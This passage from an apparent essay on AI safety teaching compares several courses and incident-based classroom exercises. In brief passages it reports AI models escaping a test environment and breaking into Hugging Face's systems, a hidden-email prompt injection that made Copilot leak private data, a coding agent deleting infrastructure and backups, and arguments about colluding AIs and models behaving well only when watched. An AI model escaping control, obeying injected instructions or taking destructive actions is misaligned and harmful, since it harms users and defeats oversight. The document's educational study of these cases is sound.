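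The Tokyo course has the least system-level teaching of the four but the assignment that does the most to join the two views. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a weekly session of three and a half hours in which students listen for up to 100 minutes, work in fixed groups for an hour and then present their work. The course has no programming. At the midpoint, each group presents one failure, such as hallucination or a badly specified reward, with a way to test for it and one or two remedies. The final project is a plan covering the risks, the people affected, possible harms, evaluation methods, success criteria and the reasons for the proposed remedies. The project and its presentation are worth half the grade.

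Suppose a group chose the refund agent. It would list the shop and its honest customers among the people affected, since honest customers may face stricter checks later. For the evaluation, it might write 200 test chats in which the courier has a signature on file, and call the agent acceptable if it pays no more than two of these claims. Among the remedies, it could compare retraining with a refund tool that looks up the courier's record. This plan would come close to using both views on one problem. But it could miss the support manager and the quarterly sales target. The refunds don't harm the manager, and the brief has students identify who might be harmed but not whose decisions made the harm likely. Another heading in the report would cover this, although students would need some teaching on how to fill it in.

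Angelou's students do written work every week. In both *Phil 122, Queens College, City University of New York, Fall 2024* (Angelou, 2024) and *Phil 122, Queens College, City University of New York, Spring 2025* (Angelou, 2025), self-reviews count for 20% of the grade, and a mid-term and a final for 40% each. The self-reviews are meant to help students track their progress and organise their notes. Since the course is online and students work through it in their own time, the self-reviews may also be the easiest place to add a question that connects one week with another.

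### The Tokyo survey

None of the other three courses seems to have published figures on its results. The Shibaura Institute sent an anonymous, voluntary questionnaire to all 35 students at the end of the 2024 course, and 19 (54%) gave valid answers. Three questions covered how far students had achieved the course's aims, and two covered their engagement and satisfaction. The table gives the published percentages as numbers of students, with 5 as the best mark.

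| Question | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning fundamentals | 13 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Breadth of applications | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Ethics and safety reasoning in deployment | 11 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| How proactive the student was | 11 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Overall satisfaction | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

On each of the three learning questions, 16 of the 19 students who answered chose one of the top two marks. Tan and colleagues think the matching results for safety reasoning and technical knowledge suggest that mixing lectures with group analysis helped students reason about failures in context. But the results would also match if students liked the course and marked everything high. If none of the 16 students who did not answer would have chosen one of the top two marks, the share would fall from 84% to 46%.

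Tan and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. The survey may over-represent satisfied students, and it cannot show that the course caused any gain. They gave no quiz before and after the course, and nobody marked the final reports blind against a rubric. They also asked about ethics and safety in a single survey question, so a student who had understood badly specified rewards but nothing about deployment could honestly have given a 5. The final reports would be better evidence, because a marker could count how many of the seven groups named both a cause in training and a cause in the organisation.

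Ten students answered each of two open questions, and their written comments are more useful for planning a course. Some wanted more specific cases, others wanted small demonstrations or coding, and some thought there were too many guest lectures. Tan and colleagues plan to keep one or two talks and use the time saved for a session in which groups work through an evaluation and mitigation plan for a single scenario. In that session, students could consider a customer-service manager's decisions alongside the model's training.

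One group's project later became a workshop paper at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. This shows what a strong group can do, but not what the average student learned.

### Angelou's list of what can go wrong

In *I designed an AI safety course for a philosophy department*, Angelou describes an approach that combines philosophy, AI safety and science, technology and society (STS), the study of how technologies and social institutions shape each other. The approach draws on Angelou's training in all three, so the course did not need a visitor to teach STS. The 2023 syllabus had no separate STS unit and covered the field mainly through single readings, such as a chapter on risk and responsibility by the STS scholar Sheila Jasanoff and a piece that links loss of control over AI to "normal accidents", the idea that some complex systems will produce accidents however careful their operators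 are.

*Teaching* lists four runs of Angelou's course, from autumn 2023 to spring 2025. Before the fourth, Angelou wrote *Failure Modes of Teaching AI Safety*, which describes five things that can go wrong. Most had not happened in Angelou's own classes. Students may come to see alignment as a lost cause, meet the problem without its history, get more excited about what AI can do than concerned about its risks, object that sexist or racist algorithms matter more, or finish with nothing to do next.

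The objection about sexist and racist algorithms bears most directly on joining the two views. Angelou answers it by showing that biased algorithms are a form of misalignment that is happening now, and that AI ethics should not oppose AI safety. This works well for the health-care model trained on past spending, which had a bad objective, but less well for predictive policing, where officers' patrols are part of the problem. A teacher who calls both cases misalignment avoids an argument in class but leaves out the police department, which a student with the system-level view would want to examine first. It would be better to let students apply the term to both cases and find out where it stops being useful.

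Two of Angelou's other remedies could also help. Angelou suggests connecting the material to fields students already know, to give them something to do next. Many of these students major in psychology or economics. An economics student can explain the support manager's incentives without new vocabulary, and a psychology student can explain why tired reviewers trust a high rating. Angelou also recommends teaching the history of AI, from rule-based systems to neural networks. A week on aircraft and ferry accidents would give students a history for the system-level view too.

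### Is one unit enough?

Teaching the sociotechnical material in a single block does not save any hours, although limited time is the most obvious argument for doing so. Six hours on Thursday take as long as ninety minutes on each of four days. The block does give Barez an afternoon long enough for a policy exercise, and one set of materials to prepare instead of four. However, STPA alone takes weeks to learn, so Thursday can introduce system-level questions but hardly a method for answering them.

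Guest expertise is a better argument for a single unit, at least at Oxford. One of Barez's guest tutors, Marta Ziosi, had helped to draft the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to the AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025), and few alignment researchers could teach that subject as well as she could. Robert Trager, who directs the initiative, was among Friday's speakers. A single block also makes it easy to book such people. The other courses used guests differently. All three of Henderson's listed guests came for technical topics, and the three invited talks in Tokyo were about building a language model, the theory of agents, and alignment, so the guests in these two courses added depth to the technical side, which already had most of the time. When a guest teaches the sociotechnical unit, the regular teacher has to connect it to the other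 days, as Barak tried to do at Harvard.

A clearly separate unit protects the sociotechnical perspective, which can otherwise fade. The description that Angelou used in 2024 and 2025, for example, mentions philosophy, AI risk and ethics but not STS. A unit can also introduce longer courses. The University of Oxford's *Course Information Sheet for entry in 2026-27* (2025) lists *Autonomous Systems Safety & Governance* as a separate option for the same doctoral students, and the AI Governance Initiative announced that another researcher would teach them a course on AI governance in the new year. Those students may need Thursday only to learn why the longer courses matter. People from other departments could attend Barez's lectures but not the labs, so Thursday morning may have been the only teaching some of them received on the subject.

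However, students may treat the unit as an appendix. One test is whether anything else in the course would have to change if the unit were removed. If Barez had cancelled Thursday, the other three days and the report could have gone ahead as written. Henderson would lose a half-session and two late weeks, but most projects could still go ahead. An early 2023 alignment course at BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, made its governance week replaceable. Reynolds's *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* notes that the seventh week was on governance by default, with agent foundations, the theory of idealised agents, as the alternative. People reading a syllabus can also get the impression that governance is peripheral. Zhang, who recommended Henderson's seminar in a comment on the forum LessWrong, called it a graduate course on "technical AI safety topics". That is only one person's description,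 and governance had two of the seminar's ten sessions.

The unit's place in the schedule matters less than whether other coursework depends on it. The Thursday session could stay where it is if the report, which was already due afterwards, had to include 300 words on who would have noticed the chosen failure and who had the power to stop it. The AI Governance Initiative says that Barez's course drew a larger audience than expected and received "excellent feedback". It is describing its own course and published no figures, so the feedback does not settle whether students used the session's ideas afterwards.

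### Coherence in the four courses

The Tokyo course has the most useful recurring element. Students plan an evaluation in week 4 and return to the same structure in week 7, adding the affected people. Princeton's debates also recur, but they can be about anything. Barez returns on Wednesday to the deceptive models from Monday's lecture, but the schedule does not show the obvious next step of asking on Thursday how a regulator or an employer should deal with a model that behaves well only when watched. Angelou uses three perspectives throughout the course but does not follow a single case through it.

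Only the Tokyo assignment comes close to requiring both views, but the Tokyo course teaches little of the system-level one. The Oxford course spends a full day on the system-level view but sets no written work that depends on it. Ending the Oxford course with the Tokyo assignment would probably improve coherence more than adding another day to either course.

Henderson's debates have students argue about whether a single paper is good. To address the conflict between the system-level and agent-level views, a panel could instead debate Dobbe's claim that a system can be safe even if it contains an unreliable model. Tan and colleagues treat AI ethics, with its interest in values and social effects, as complementary to safety but distinct from it, which leaves little to argue about. They also cite a 2021 survey in which 58% of Japanese students named unemployment as their main moral concern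 about AI and 3% named AI mistakes. The seven-week plan covers mistakes at length but does not list unemployment. The survey predates ChatGPT, and students' worries need not decide a syllabus, but the plan gives students no occasion to ask why their main concern is missing.

Readers raised the issue of how Angelou's course handled disagreement as soon as the 2023 syllabus appeared. One worried that nearly all the required reading came from a single intellectual community, and wanted students to be able to tell uncontroversial facts from views that other faculty members would find crazy. Another suggested including well-known sceptics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun. A third asked whether Angelou would collect data on how students responded. Angelou does not seem to have published any.

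## Following a risk pathway from cause to defence: BlueDot Impact

BlueDot Impact, which had once made the governance week of its alignment course replaceable, rebuilt its courses in 2025 around risk pathways. Some steps on a pathway concern what a model does and others what companies or governments do, so a student who knows only the agent-level or only the system-level view will probably be unable to follow the whole pathway.

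### Five layers of defence

BlueDot began in 2021 as reading groups in Cambridge. *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* describes it as a spin-out of Cambridge Effective Altruism, founded by the team that had run earlier rounds of the alignment course. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, its first course had 400 participants in 2022, and it added governance and biosecurity from 2023. By late 2024 it taught all three subjects in separate courses.

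BlueDot Impact (2025) gives two reasons for the redesign. The first was o3, a reasoning model OpenAI announced in December 2024. Its test results surprised even experts and persuaded the staff that their courses were not comprehensive enough. The second was more than 50 interviews with people who work on AI safety. The staff asked how soon AI could pose major risks, what it would cost to keep such systems under control, how quickly bad actors would get them, whether AI would favour attackers or defenders, and how much evidence governments would need before acting. Interviewees who worried most about bad actors tended towards government control of AI training, while those who worried most about concentrated power preferred decentralised training and a more resilient society.

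BlueDot used defence in depth to plan its courses without settling that argument. Nuclear reactors have containment vessels as well as backup cooling, and airliners have a second pilot as well as air traffic control, because their designers expect some safeguards to fail. BlueDot uses a five-slice version of the Swiss cheese model, which Hendrycks also teaches.

| Layer | Example measures | Specialists BlueDot wanted to train |
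|---|---|---|
| Prevent the training of dangerous models | Control of computing power, regulation, treaties | Treaty negotiators, chip security experts, policy designers |
| Detect dangerous capabilities and actions | Capability tests, interpretability, audits | Interpretability researchers, capability evaluators, compliance auditors |
| Constrain dangerous actions | Alignment, AI control, defences against jailbreaks | Control engineers, alignment researchers, red-teamers (who attack a system to find its weaknesses) |
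| Withstand dangerous actions | Stronger biosecurity and cybersecurity, crisis response | Biosecurity experts, cybersecurity specialists, crisis responders |
| Adapt to advanced AI | Economic reform, new forms of governance | Economists, governance researchers, philosophers |

The layers group measures by their intended purpose. Nearly all the measures under "constrain" are agent-level, while those under "prevent", "withstand" and "adapt" are mostly about institutions. "Detect" includes both, since an interpretability researcher examines the model and a compliance auditor examines the company that built it, so it is the natural place to teach the two views together.

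### The early 2026 course

BlueDot Impact recommends taking its *AGI Strategy* course first. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The course is free and online, and takes 25 hours over either five days or five weeks. In each unit, participants spend three hours reading and writing, then two hours discussing the material on Zoom with about eight peers and a facilitator.

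In early 2026, BlueDot Impact's course opened with the race between AI developers. The Unit 1 readings included *It's practically impossible to run a big AI company ethically*, so students learned about competitive pressure before they had studied a model. Hendrycks's textbook uses the reverse order. BlueDot's second unit covered the causes of AI progress.

Students began the third unit, on pathways to harm, with 55 minutes of readings on the threats as a whole, then spent 35 minutes deciding which mattered most. They then chose among four options: power concentration, gradual disempowerment, catastrophic pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure. None of the four centred on a misaligned model, but the opening readings did cover that threat. They included Holden Karnofsky's argument that AI systems no cleverer than people could still defeat humanity if they worked together.

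The fourth unit had three layers instead of five. Students spent 30 minutes on preventing dangerous training, 50 on constraining dangerous capabilities and 30 on withstanding dangerous actions. *A Playbook for Securing AI*, written by a participant in June 2026, describes the second layer as partly about how a company could know that it had trained a dangerous system, so BlueDot seems to have merged detection into that layer. Adaptation remained mainly as optional reading under the third layer.

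### Gradual disempowerment, step by step

The method works best when a pathway has an attacker. In BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse*, someone who wants to shut down a power grid has to get through several stages in order, and AI may make each stage cheaper and faster. To use invented numbers, suppose there are five stages and each succeeds half the time, so the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI raises the success rate at every stage to 80%, the attack succeeds 33% of the time. But a defender who can cut the success rate at any one stage to 10% brings that back down to about 4%, which is why a student should look for the stage that is easiest to block. The agent-level view still matters here, because BlueDot warns that defenders may come to rely on AI systems they do not fully understand.

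*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over what happens to them without any attacker, and without any AI system setting out to take power. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, it argues, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work. In the United States, pay for labour has been around 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI can do most work better, companies that keep human workers will lose out to companies that replace them. States funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to their citizens.

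At each step, a student has questions to ask about the models and questions to ask about the institutions.

| Step | About the models | About the institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Companies hand decisions to AI agents | Do the agents do what their owners want when nobody checks? | Which rivals force a cautious company to follow? |
| Less income goes to workers | Which jobs can models do without help? | Who owns the systems, and does anyone share out the gains? |
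| States depend on taxes from AI profits | Would a model advising a ministry point out that citizens are losing influence? | What does the government still need citizens for? |
| AI shapes culture and opinion | Has training taught models to persuade people or to inform them? | Who decides what the models promote? |
| People try to reverse the change | Would the models accept it? | Does anyone still have the skill and the authority? |

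The first row shows why neither column is enough. If the online shop retrains its refund agent until it follows the policy perfectly, the agent-level problem is solved, but the shop now has a good reason to dismiss its two reviewers. When its competitors do the same, each has made a sensible decision with a well-behaved agent, but together they have moved further along the pathway. Kulveit and colleagues state that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient to prevent disempowerment. A student could even argue that good alignment speeds it up. But badly aligned agents would also do harm, and honest ones might help citizens see what was happening in time to object. The answer depends on what people would do with trustworthy agents, which alignment research alone can't settle.

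Kulveit and colleagues also give students a way to connect the vocabularies by using the word "alignment" for societal systems as well as for AI, to mean how far a system satisfies what people want. They describe an economy in which output keeps growing while most activity serves AI operations instead of human needs. Alignment researchers will recognise this as Goodhart's law, because growth was a useful measure of welfare until something began to increase output without improving welfare. The same law applies to a refund agent and to a national economy, which is a better link than most of the courses in earlier sections offer.

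### Where the method strains

The technical course that BlueDot teaches alongside *AGI Strategy* has an exercise called "Break the kill chain". A *kill chain* is the series of stages an attacker must complete, and the defender wins by breaking any one of them. One participant's page, *Technical AI Safety*, reports a full kill chain analysis of gradual disempowerment, which it defines as a loss of agency "without any single catastrophic event". Such an analysis can list causes, but it is harder to see what breaking the chain would mean.

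The arithmetic also changes when any one of several routes could be enough to cause the harm. Suppose citizens could lose their hold on the government in three ways: the government stops needing their taxes, companies buy influence over policy, or AI-driven media shape what voters want. If each has an independent 50% chance of being enough, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. Closing one route completely lowers that to 75%, a cut of one seventh, whereas a partial defence at one stage in the infrastructure example cut the risk eightfold. A closed route can also reopen. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a state that tries to protect human jobs, which gives companies a reason to spend their growing wealth on getting the policy reversed.

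This also weakens the case for defence in depth. Regulators, voters and the press would count as separate layers against most threats, but on this pathway the same economic change wears down all of them.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, attributes part of the problem to vocabulary, and prefers "risk pathway modelling" to the common term "threat modelling" because the latter implies a threat actor. For a biological weapon, Chin identifies a hazard (a model with dangerous capabilities), an event (the release of a biological agent) and a consequence (mass injury and death). A student would have trouble identifying the event for gradual disempowerment. Chin describes gradual loss of control as arising from many interacting parties along a non-linear path, and recommends techniques such as STPA for non-linear risks. The readings that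 BlueDot listed for this pathway and for the defence layers did not include STPA.

The three layers were also a poor fit for this pathway. A treaty against training dangerous models might slow everything down, but it targets systems that are dangerous in themselves. Techniques for constraining models matter less if the models already obey. That leaves the third layer. Its only required reading in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* was an essay by the programmer Vitalik Buterin in favour of building defensive and decentralised technology, and the readings on how societies could adapt were optional. The "adapt" layer in the 2025 plan, with its economists and philosophers, would have given students more material.

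A teacher could adjust the exercise by asking students for warning signs instead of a link to break. Students might decide what they would do if labour's share of the US economy fell from 60% to 50%, and who would have the authority to do it. Even then, each year's figure may look tolerable beside the one before, a problem Hendrycks discusses as drift into failure.

Students should also test whether the pathway would happen at all. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. The three required readings in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* in early 2026 seemed unlikely to raise this doubt, since one was BlueDot's own summary of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and another was co-written by Luke Drago, who had worked for BlueDot as its governance specialist.

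### The later 2026 version

BlueDot changed the course again during 2026, and the unit titles no longer mention layers. The three pathways are now loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse, followed by a part called "Bring the arguments together". The fourth unit covers strategies for the transition to AGI, with parts on the technical challenge, on pacing and alternative strategies, and on objections. Students finish the unit with their own assessment of the situation.

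Giving loss of control its own pathway joins the system-level and agent-level views better. Students can now ask both what goals a model learned and why its developers failed to stop it. In early 2026, most of the agent-level material came later, in the layer on constraining models. But all three pathways now have an obvious culprit, whether an AI system, a would-be autocrat or someone with a pathogen. The new list suits the pathway method better partly because it omits gradual disempowerment, the case the method handled worst. BlueDot may still teach gradual disempowerment under one of these headings, but students can no longer choose it by name.

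The first unit now includes a part called "Responding to the Hugging Face incident". According to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, 2026), AI models that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, called the incident a turning point, and it would be hard to leave out of a course on the race to build AGI.

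Because the incident comes right after competition and coordination problems in the course, students will probably explain it first by the pressure on companies to move fast. The agent-level explanation needs the unit on loss of control, which comes two weeks later in the part-time version. If the facilitator brings the incident back then, students can check whether their first explanation was complete. Otherwise, the course will have used its best recent case to teach only the system-level explanation.

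### Participants and outcome figures

Few participants have published accounts, and those who do are likely to be the keen ones. *A Playbook for Securing AI* is by a participant who had used "AI safety", "AI alignment" and "AI control" more or less interchangeably before the course, and could afterwards explain why control is a backup in case alignment fails. The participant found the division between misuse and misalignment clarifying but "somewhat artificial", because a misused AI and a misaligned one could look identical from outside. However, the participant's notes list correlated failures across several systems under misuse, although such failures need no bad actor. Sorting threats by whether a person or a machine is to blame leaves no category for accidents like the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster.

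*A gradual disempowerment reading list* (Collins, 2026) connected the views much better. Collins recommends the course and became interested in gradual disempowerment through its weekly discussions. The list puts Kulveit and colleagues beside older research on automation, such as Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of automation*, which explains how operators who handle only the exceptions get too little practice to handle them well. That applies directly to the shop's reviewers, who no longer process refunds themselves. Collins also notes that it is hard to keep people in charge because statistical predictions have beaten human judgement in some fields since the 1950s, so handing over decisions often brings benefits. BlueDot's discussions prompted the connection, but much of the knowledge behind it came from elsewhere, as Collins had been writing about automated decisions long before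 taking the course.

BlueDot's own figures are about careers. In 2025 it reported that it had trained about 5,000 people and that around 1,000 graduates, or one in five, now worked in "high-impact jobs". It has also claimed on its home page that 25% of graduates find impactful roles within six months. BlueDot decides what counts as impactful and may have used different definitions for the two figures, neither of which has a comparison group.

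BlueDot also benefits when these numbers are high. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* says that the organisation runs "a talent pipeline, not just a course", scouting for promising participants and introducing them to employers. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, gave BlueDot about $5 million because its courses aim to help people increase the impact of their careers (*BlueDot Impact General Support*, 2024), and BlueDot has since raised $71 million in total. Its backers fund it to place people in the field, so it has every reason to count placements generously. BlueDot also selects its participants, some of whom would have found jobs in the field anyway. Dillan, in *Reading group for BlueDot AGI Strategy curriculum*, describes applying unsuccessfully for a cohort in 2026 and then organising an independent group to work through the same material.

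Even a perfect count would not measure coherence, because a graduate can get a job in interpretability without ever explaining a failure in terms of the institutions behind it. The course's final unit also encourages students to specialise by having them choose one area to study in depth.

### The specialist tracks

After *AGI Strategy*, participants can move on to technical safety, governance or biosecurity. In spring 2026, the first four units of the technical track were almost entirely about how to train models, test them and look inside them. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* then had readings on the same four pathways that *AGI Strategy* offered. A student who had studied power concentration in the first course could return to it knowing what evaluations and interpretability tools can do. Most of the courses in earlier sections don't return to a topic in this way.

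It is unclear whether this changes how graduates think. *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, by a software engineer, singles out the unit on interpretability, which led to a new research project, and praises the discussions for bringing out disagreements in the field. The participant who analysed gradual disempowerment came away most interested in evaluation and detection. Both are respectable results for a technical course, but neither shows a graduate using the system-level view.

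The governance track has become more separate from BlueDot Impact's other courses. In July 2026 BlueDot listed it as a 25-hour course and recommended taking *AGI Strategy* first. By late 2026, according to BlueDot's *Frontier AI Governance*, it took 40 hours and required no previous BlueDot course, although some familiarity with AI capabilities and risks would help. Someone can now complete it without having followed a pathway through the technical layers. It also excludes corporate compliance and companies' internal policies on using AI. BlueDot's system-level teaching is therefore mainly about governments and the companies that build frontier models, and it gives little attention to the people who would have to fix the refund tool's missing courier check.

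Another teacher's adaptation shows how easily a course can teach some layers without the others. Abdullahi's *AGI Strategy for Leaders in Government* turns the course into five 90-minute sessions for state and local officials. The session on defence in depth becomes a "governance toolkit" of laws and risk standards. This choice makes sense because officials can't retrain a model, but they do buy AI systems, and an official who has never heard of reward hacking won't know to ask a supplier about it.

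No required work clearly calls for both views. BlueDot gives certificates instead of grades, and the early 2026 course ended with a personal action plan and an optional one-page proposal. A student could write either one entirely about treaties or entirely about model testing. With little extra work, the plan could call for both views if students had to name the pathway it would interrupt, at which step, and one thing about models and one about institutions that would have to be true for the plan to work.

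BlueDot exposes students to disagreement, and the later version of its course has a part on objections. But its 2025 plan left little room for objections to the layers themselves. BlueDot wrote that people will argue about what counts as dangerous, but that the debate should be about how thick each layer is, not whether the layers are needed. That framing allows for disagreement over budgets, but Dobbe's argument from aviation's fallible weather models questions whether the AI model must be one of the layers at all.

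## Starting from incidents: a classroom study with the AI Incident Database

The Hugging Face break-in, which BlueDot now teaches in its first unit, is also *Incident 1604* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. A teacher can begin with such a case, before introducing any method, level or pathway, and have students work back to its causes. This should suit a course that teaches both views, because students have to work out for themselves which view to apply to a real failure.

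The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, indexes harms and near harms from AI systems in use. *When AI Systems Fail*, the announcement of the database by the non-profit Partnership on AI, names aviation as one of the models for it. Aviation investigators study accidents and also incidents, which are events that substantially raise the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but if the fire burns someone, it is an accident.

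### Eighty minutes in a graduate elective

The best-documented use of the database in teaching is a single class at Carnegie Mellon University, described by Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023) in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool*. They began with repeated failures, such as Google's software tagging Black people as gorillas in 2015 and a Meta system labelling videos of Black men as primates in 2021. They suspected that developers repeat such mistakes largely because they have never heard of the earlier ones, and wanted to know whether one class could help.

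The study took place in the first lecture of a graduate elective on machine learning and society, open to students who had already passed a machine learning course. Before the lecture, students filled in a questionnaire that asked, among other things, which value was most urgent for the responsible use of machine learning. About three quarters had no training in AI ethics. Nobody mentioned safety when asked which topics, tools or applications they wanted to learn about.

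In class, the instructor gave each student a number from 1 to 40, and the student read the ten incident summaries on that page of the database. This stopped everyone from picking the latest stories. Each student then chose the incident that most caught their attention, read the report and answered six questions in one or two words each:

- Where did the story come from?
- In what domain did the incident happen?
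- What was the concern?
- Who was partly responsible?
- Who suffered harm, or could have?
- How did anyone address it?

Next, teams of four looked for an incident from 2019 or later that was not yet in the database, and submitted a report on it. A team that found nothing after 15 minutes could describe its search instead. The class ended with a discussion of the database's limits. Within three days, students answered a second questionnaire that repeated the question about values.

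The submission task is an unusual strength, because students see how the record they have just been reading is made. They also saw how slowly it grows, since the database's editors had not dealt with the class's reports nearly two weeks later.

### Small shifts among thirty students

Thirty-six students answered at least one questionnaire and 30 answered both. Two thirds (66.7%) said the activity had made them more motivated to take the course. The rest reported no change, explaining that they were already keen or already knew such cases. The 30 who answered both questionnaires chose these values as most urgent:

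| Most urgent value | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 9 | 12 |
| Fairness | 9 | 6 |
| Accountability and governance | 3 | 6 |
| Transparency | 6 | 3 |
| Privacy | 3 | 2 |
| Performance and efficiency | 0 | 1 |

Eighteen students gave the same answer both times, four moved to safety, and one moved away from it. The figures for accountability are the same. If a student who changed their mind were equally likely to move either way, a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur three times in eight. The study's tests, which cover the whole table, gave p-values of 0.22 and 0.34, so chance could easily explain the shift. Feffer and colleagues describe these values as somewhat close to the usual threshold of 0.05, though 0.22 is not close to it. They call for a larger study, which would be worth doing.

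The difference between students with and without earlier ethics training is more striking. Five of the ten with training chose accountability afterwards, compared with one of the other twenty. If training made no difference, a gap that wide would appear less than one time in a hundred. However, the questionnaire also recorded politics, gender, age and race, and with several ways to divide 30 people, at least one was likely to show a wide gap by chance. All six students who chose accountability afterwards also described themselves as left-leaning.

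Still, one plausible reason for the gap is that students who already knew that algorithms can discriminate noticed how little happened after the incidents. Thirteen of the thirty or so answers to the question about how anyone had addressed the incident were "unclear", "no" or "none", and one student wrote, "It struck me how few incidents had been truly resolved". If this is right, students who already know some theory learn more from incidents, and the first lecture is a poor place to introduce them.

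Feffer and colleagues are careful about what they claim. They studied fewer than 40 students at one university, mostly from science and engineering, who had all chosen the course. They had no control group, and talking with teammates may have changed students' minds as much as the database did. Two of the three researchers also taught the course. No student opted out, and the researchers acknowledge that students may have felt obliged to help. They tested only one activity and note that a different exercise with the same database might produce different results. Of the 31 issues that students found interesting, 16 concerned safety, and the researchers suspect that the many reports of car crashes led students to focus on it.

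The questionnaire also told students that a safe AI system "performs reliably and safely", which merges reliability and safety, two properties that Leveson separates. A student worried about a faulty component and a student worried about a dangerous arrangement of sound components would have ticked the same box. The study measured what students thought was urgent. Nobody asked them to explain a failure before and after the class, so it offers no evidence on whether they could do so from either view.

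### Two more questions

Suppose newspapers reported on the online shop's refund agent and a student chose that incident. The six answers might be "local paper", "retail", "wrong refunds", "the shop", "the shop" and "refund cap". All six are correct, but they don't explain why the refunds went wrong. They leave out what the agent's training rewarded, the reviewers' screen and the missing courier check. Leveson's warning about blame applies to the question of who was responsible, because a student who has named someone can easily stop there. One student in the real class summed up a case as "sexual bias", "Amazon", "Female applicants" and "Fired the AI algorithm". If the worksheet had asked why the algorithm preferred men, the student would have had to look at what it had learned from.

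Longer answers may not be enough unless students are also asked to connect their concerns to how the system was developed. *From Understanding to Creation* (2026) describes an AI literacy course whose instructor coded the reasoning in students' first individual assignment, an analysis of an AI technology in use. In 42% of submissions, students described the system in reasonable detail and named concerns such as bias and privacy, but did not trace them to data collection, the model's design or how developers had evaluated it.

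Two more questions would bring in the agent-level view:

1. What had the developers trained or instructed the system to do, why did it do this instead, and what record would show whether you are right?
2. If the developers had swapped in a model that behaved exactly as they intended, could the same harm still have happened, and what else would have had to change?

The first question requires evidence because students can otherwise invent a confident story about any model. To help students answer it, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups. "System factors" are the training data and feedback, the learning method, the standing instructions and the code around the model. "Contextual factors" are the task, the tools and the information available. "Cognitive errors" are visible failures to observe, understand,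 decide or act, and the term does not assume that the agent thinks like a person. Teachers should be careful with the term "system factors", because most of these factors belong to the agent-level view rather than the system-level view.

Their example, a 2025 vulnerability called EchoLeak, shows why the question about records matters. An email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal private data. From public documents, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the software around the model had failed to filter the instructions. They could not tell whether the model mistook the hidden text for its user's request or recognised it as suspect and complied anyway. These two faults probably need different training. Telling them apart would take activity logs, the model's written reasoning and a history of changes to the system. Public databases seldom have these, because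 they depend on news reports and voluntary submissions. Developers occasionally publish a cause in training, as OpenAI did after an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, but even that was only a hypothesis. So a good answer to the first question will often give two possible causes and name a missing log, which is more useful than answering "unclear".

A case from February 2026 tests both questions well. The AI Incident Database includes a first-person account by someone whose coding agent deleted the infrastructure behind an online course platform, along with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. The automatic backups were deleted too, and recovery took about 24 hours with the hosting company's help. The operator admitted relying too much on the agent, and had also started the work without the file the deployment tool uses to track what already exists. On the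 first question, the agent may not have known what it was deleting, or it may have known and not checked with its user. On the second, a more cautious agent would probably have stopped to ask, but a tired person with the same access could have made the same mistake, and the backups would have been just as exposed.

An 80-minute class may not have time for these questions. One way to make time may be to drop the search for new incidents, as Kong (2026) did in a later activity with the same database. *From Incident to Insight* describes this 75-minute class, taught at the Georgia Institute of Technology in autumn 2024 to undergraduates from many majors. Groups of three or four say what they assume went wrong, read the reports, and then decide at which stage the failure occurred, from data preparation through training and testing to deployment and maintenance. They also name root causes and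 say what would have prevented the failure. The last 35 minutes are for presentations. Kong provides a marking rubric in which root causes are one of five areas, whereas students at Carnegie Mellon earned credit for taking part.

Kong found that many students first treated AI failures as purely technical and later saw weak data governance, poor accountability or too little oversight behind them. This is a teacher's impression, without student data, but it is consistent with the small shift towards accountability at Carnegie Mellon. The material may be part of the reason. A reporter can find out who ran a system, who got hurt and whether anyone paid a fine, but seldom what reward the developers used. A course built on news reports will therefore favour the system-level view unless the teacher emphasises the agent-level view.

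### Testing alignment categories on real accidents

Raji and Dobbe did a more demanding version of this exercise. They took three categories from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, found a real case that seemed to fit each, and asked what the category missed.

Their first category was safe exploration, the problem of a system that does harm while it is still learning. In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, failed to identify a woman crossing outside a crosswalk and killed her while its operator was looking at a phone. In alignment terms, this looks like absent supervision. But US accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture", finding that Uber's managers could review what operators had been doing but rarely did. In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the driver could override the car at any moment, so the car had what alignment researchers call safe interruptibility.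 But the driver had come to rely on the automation and did nothing.

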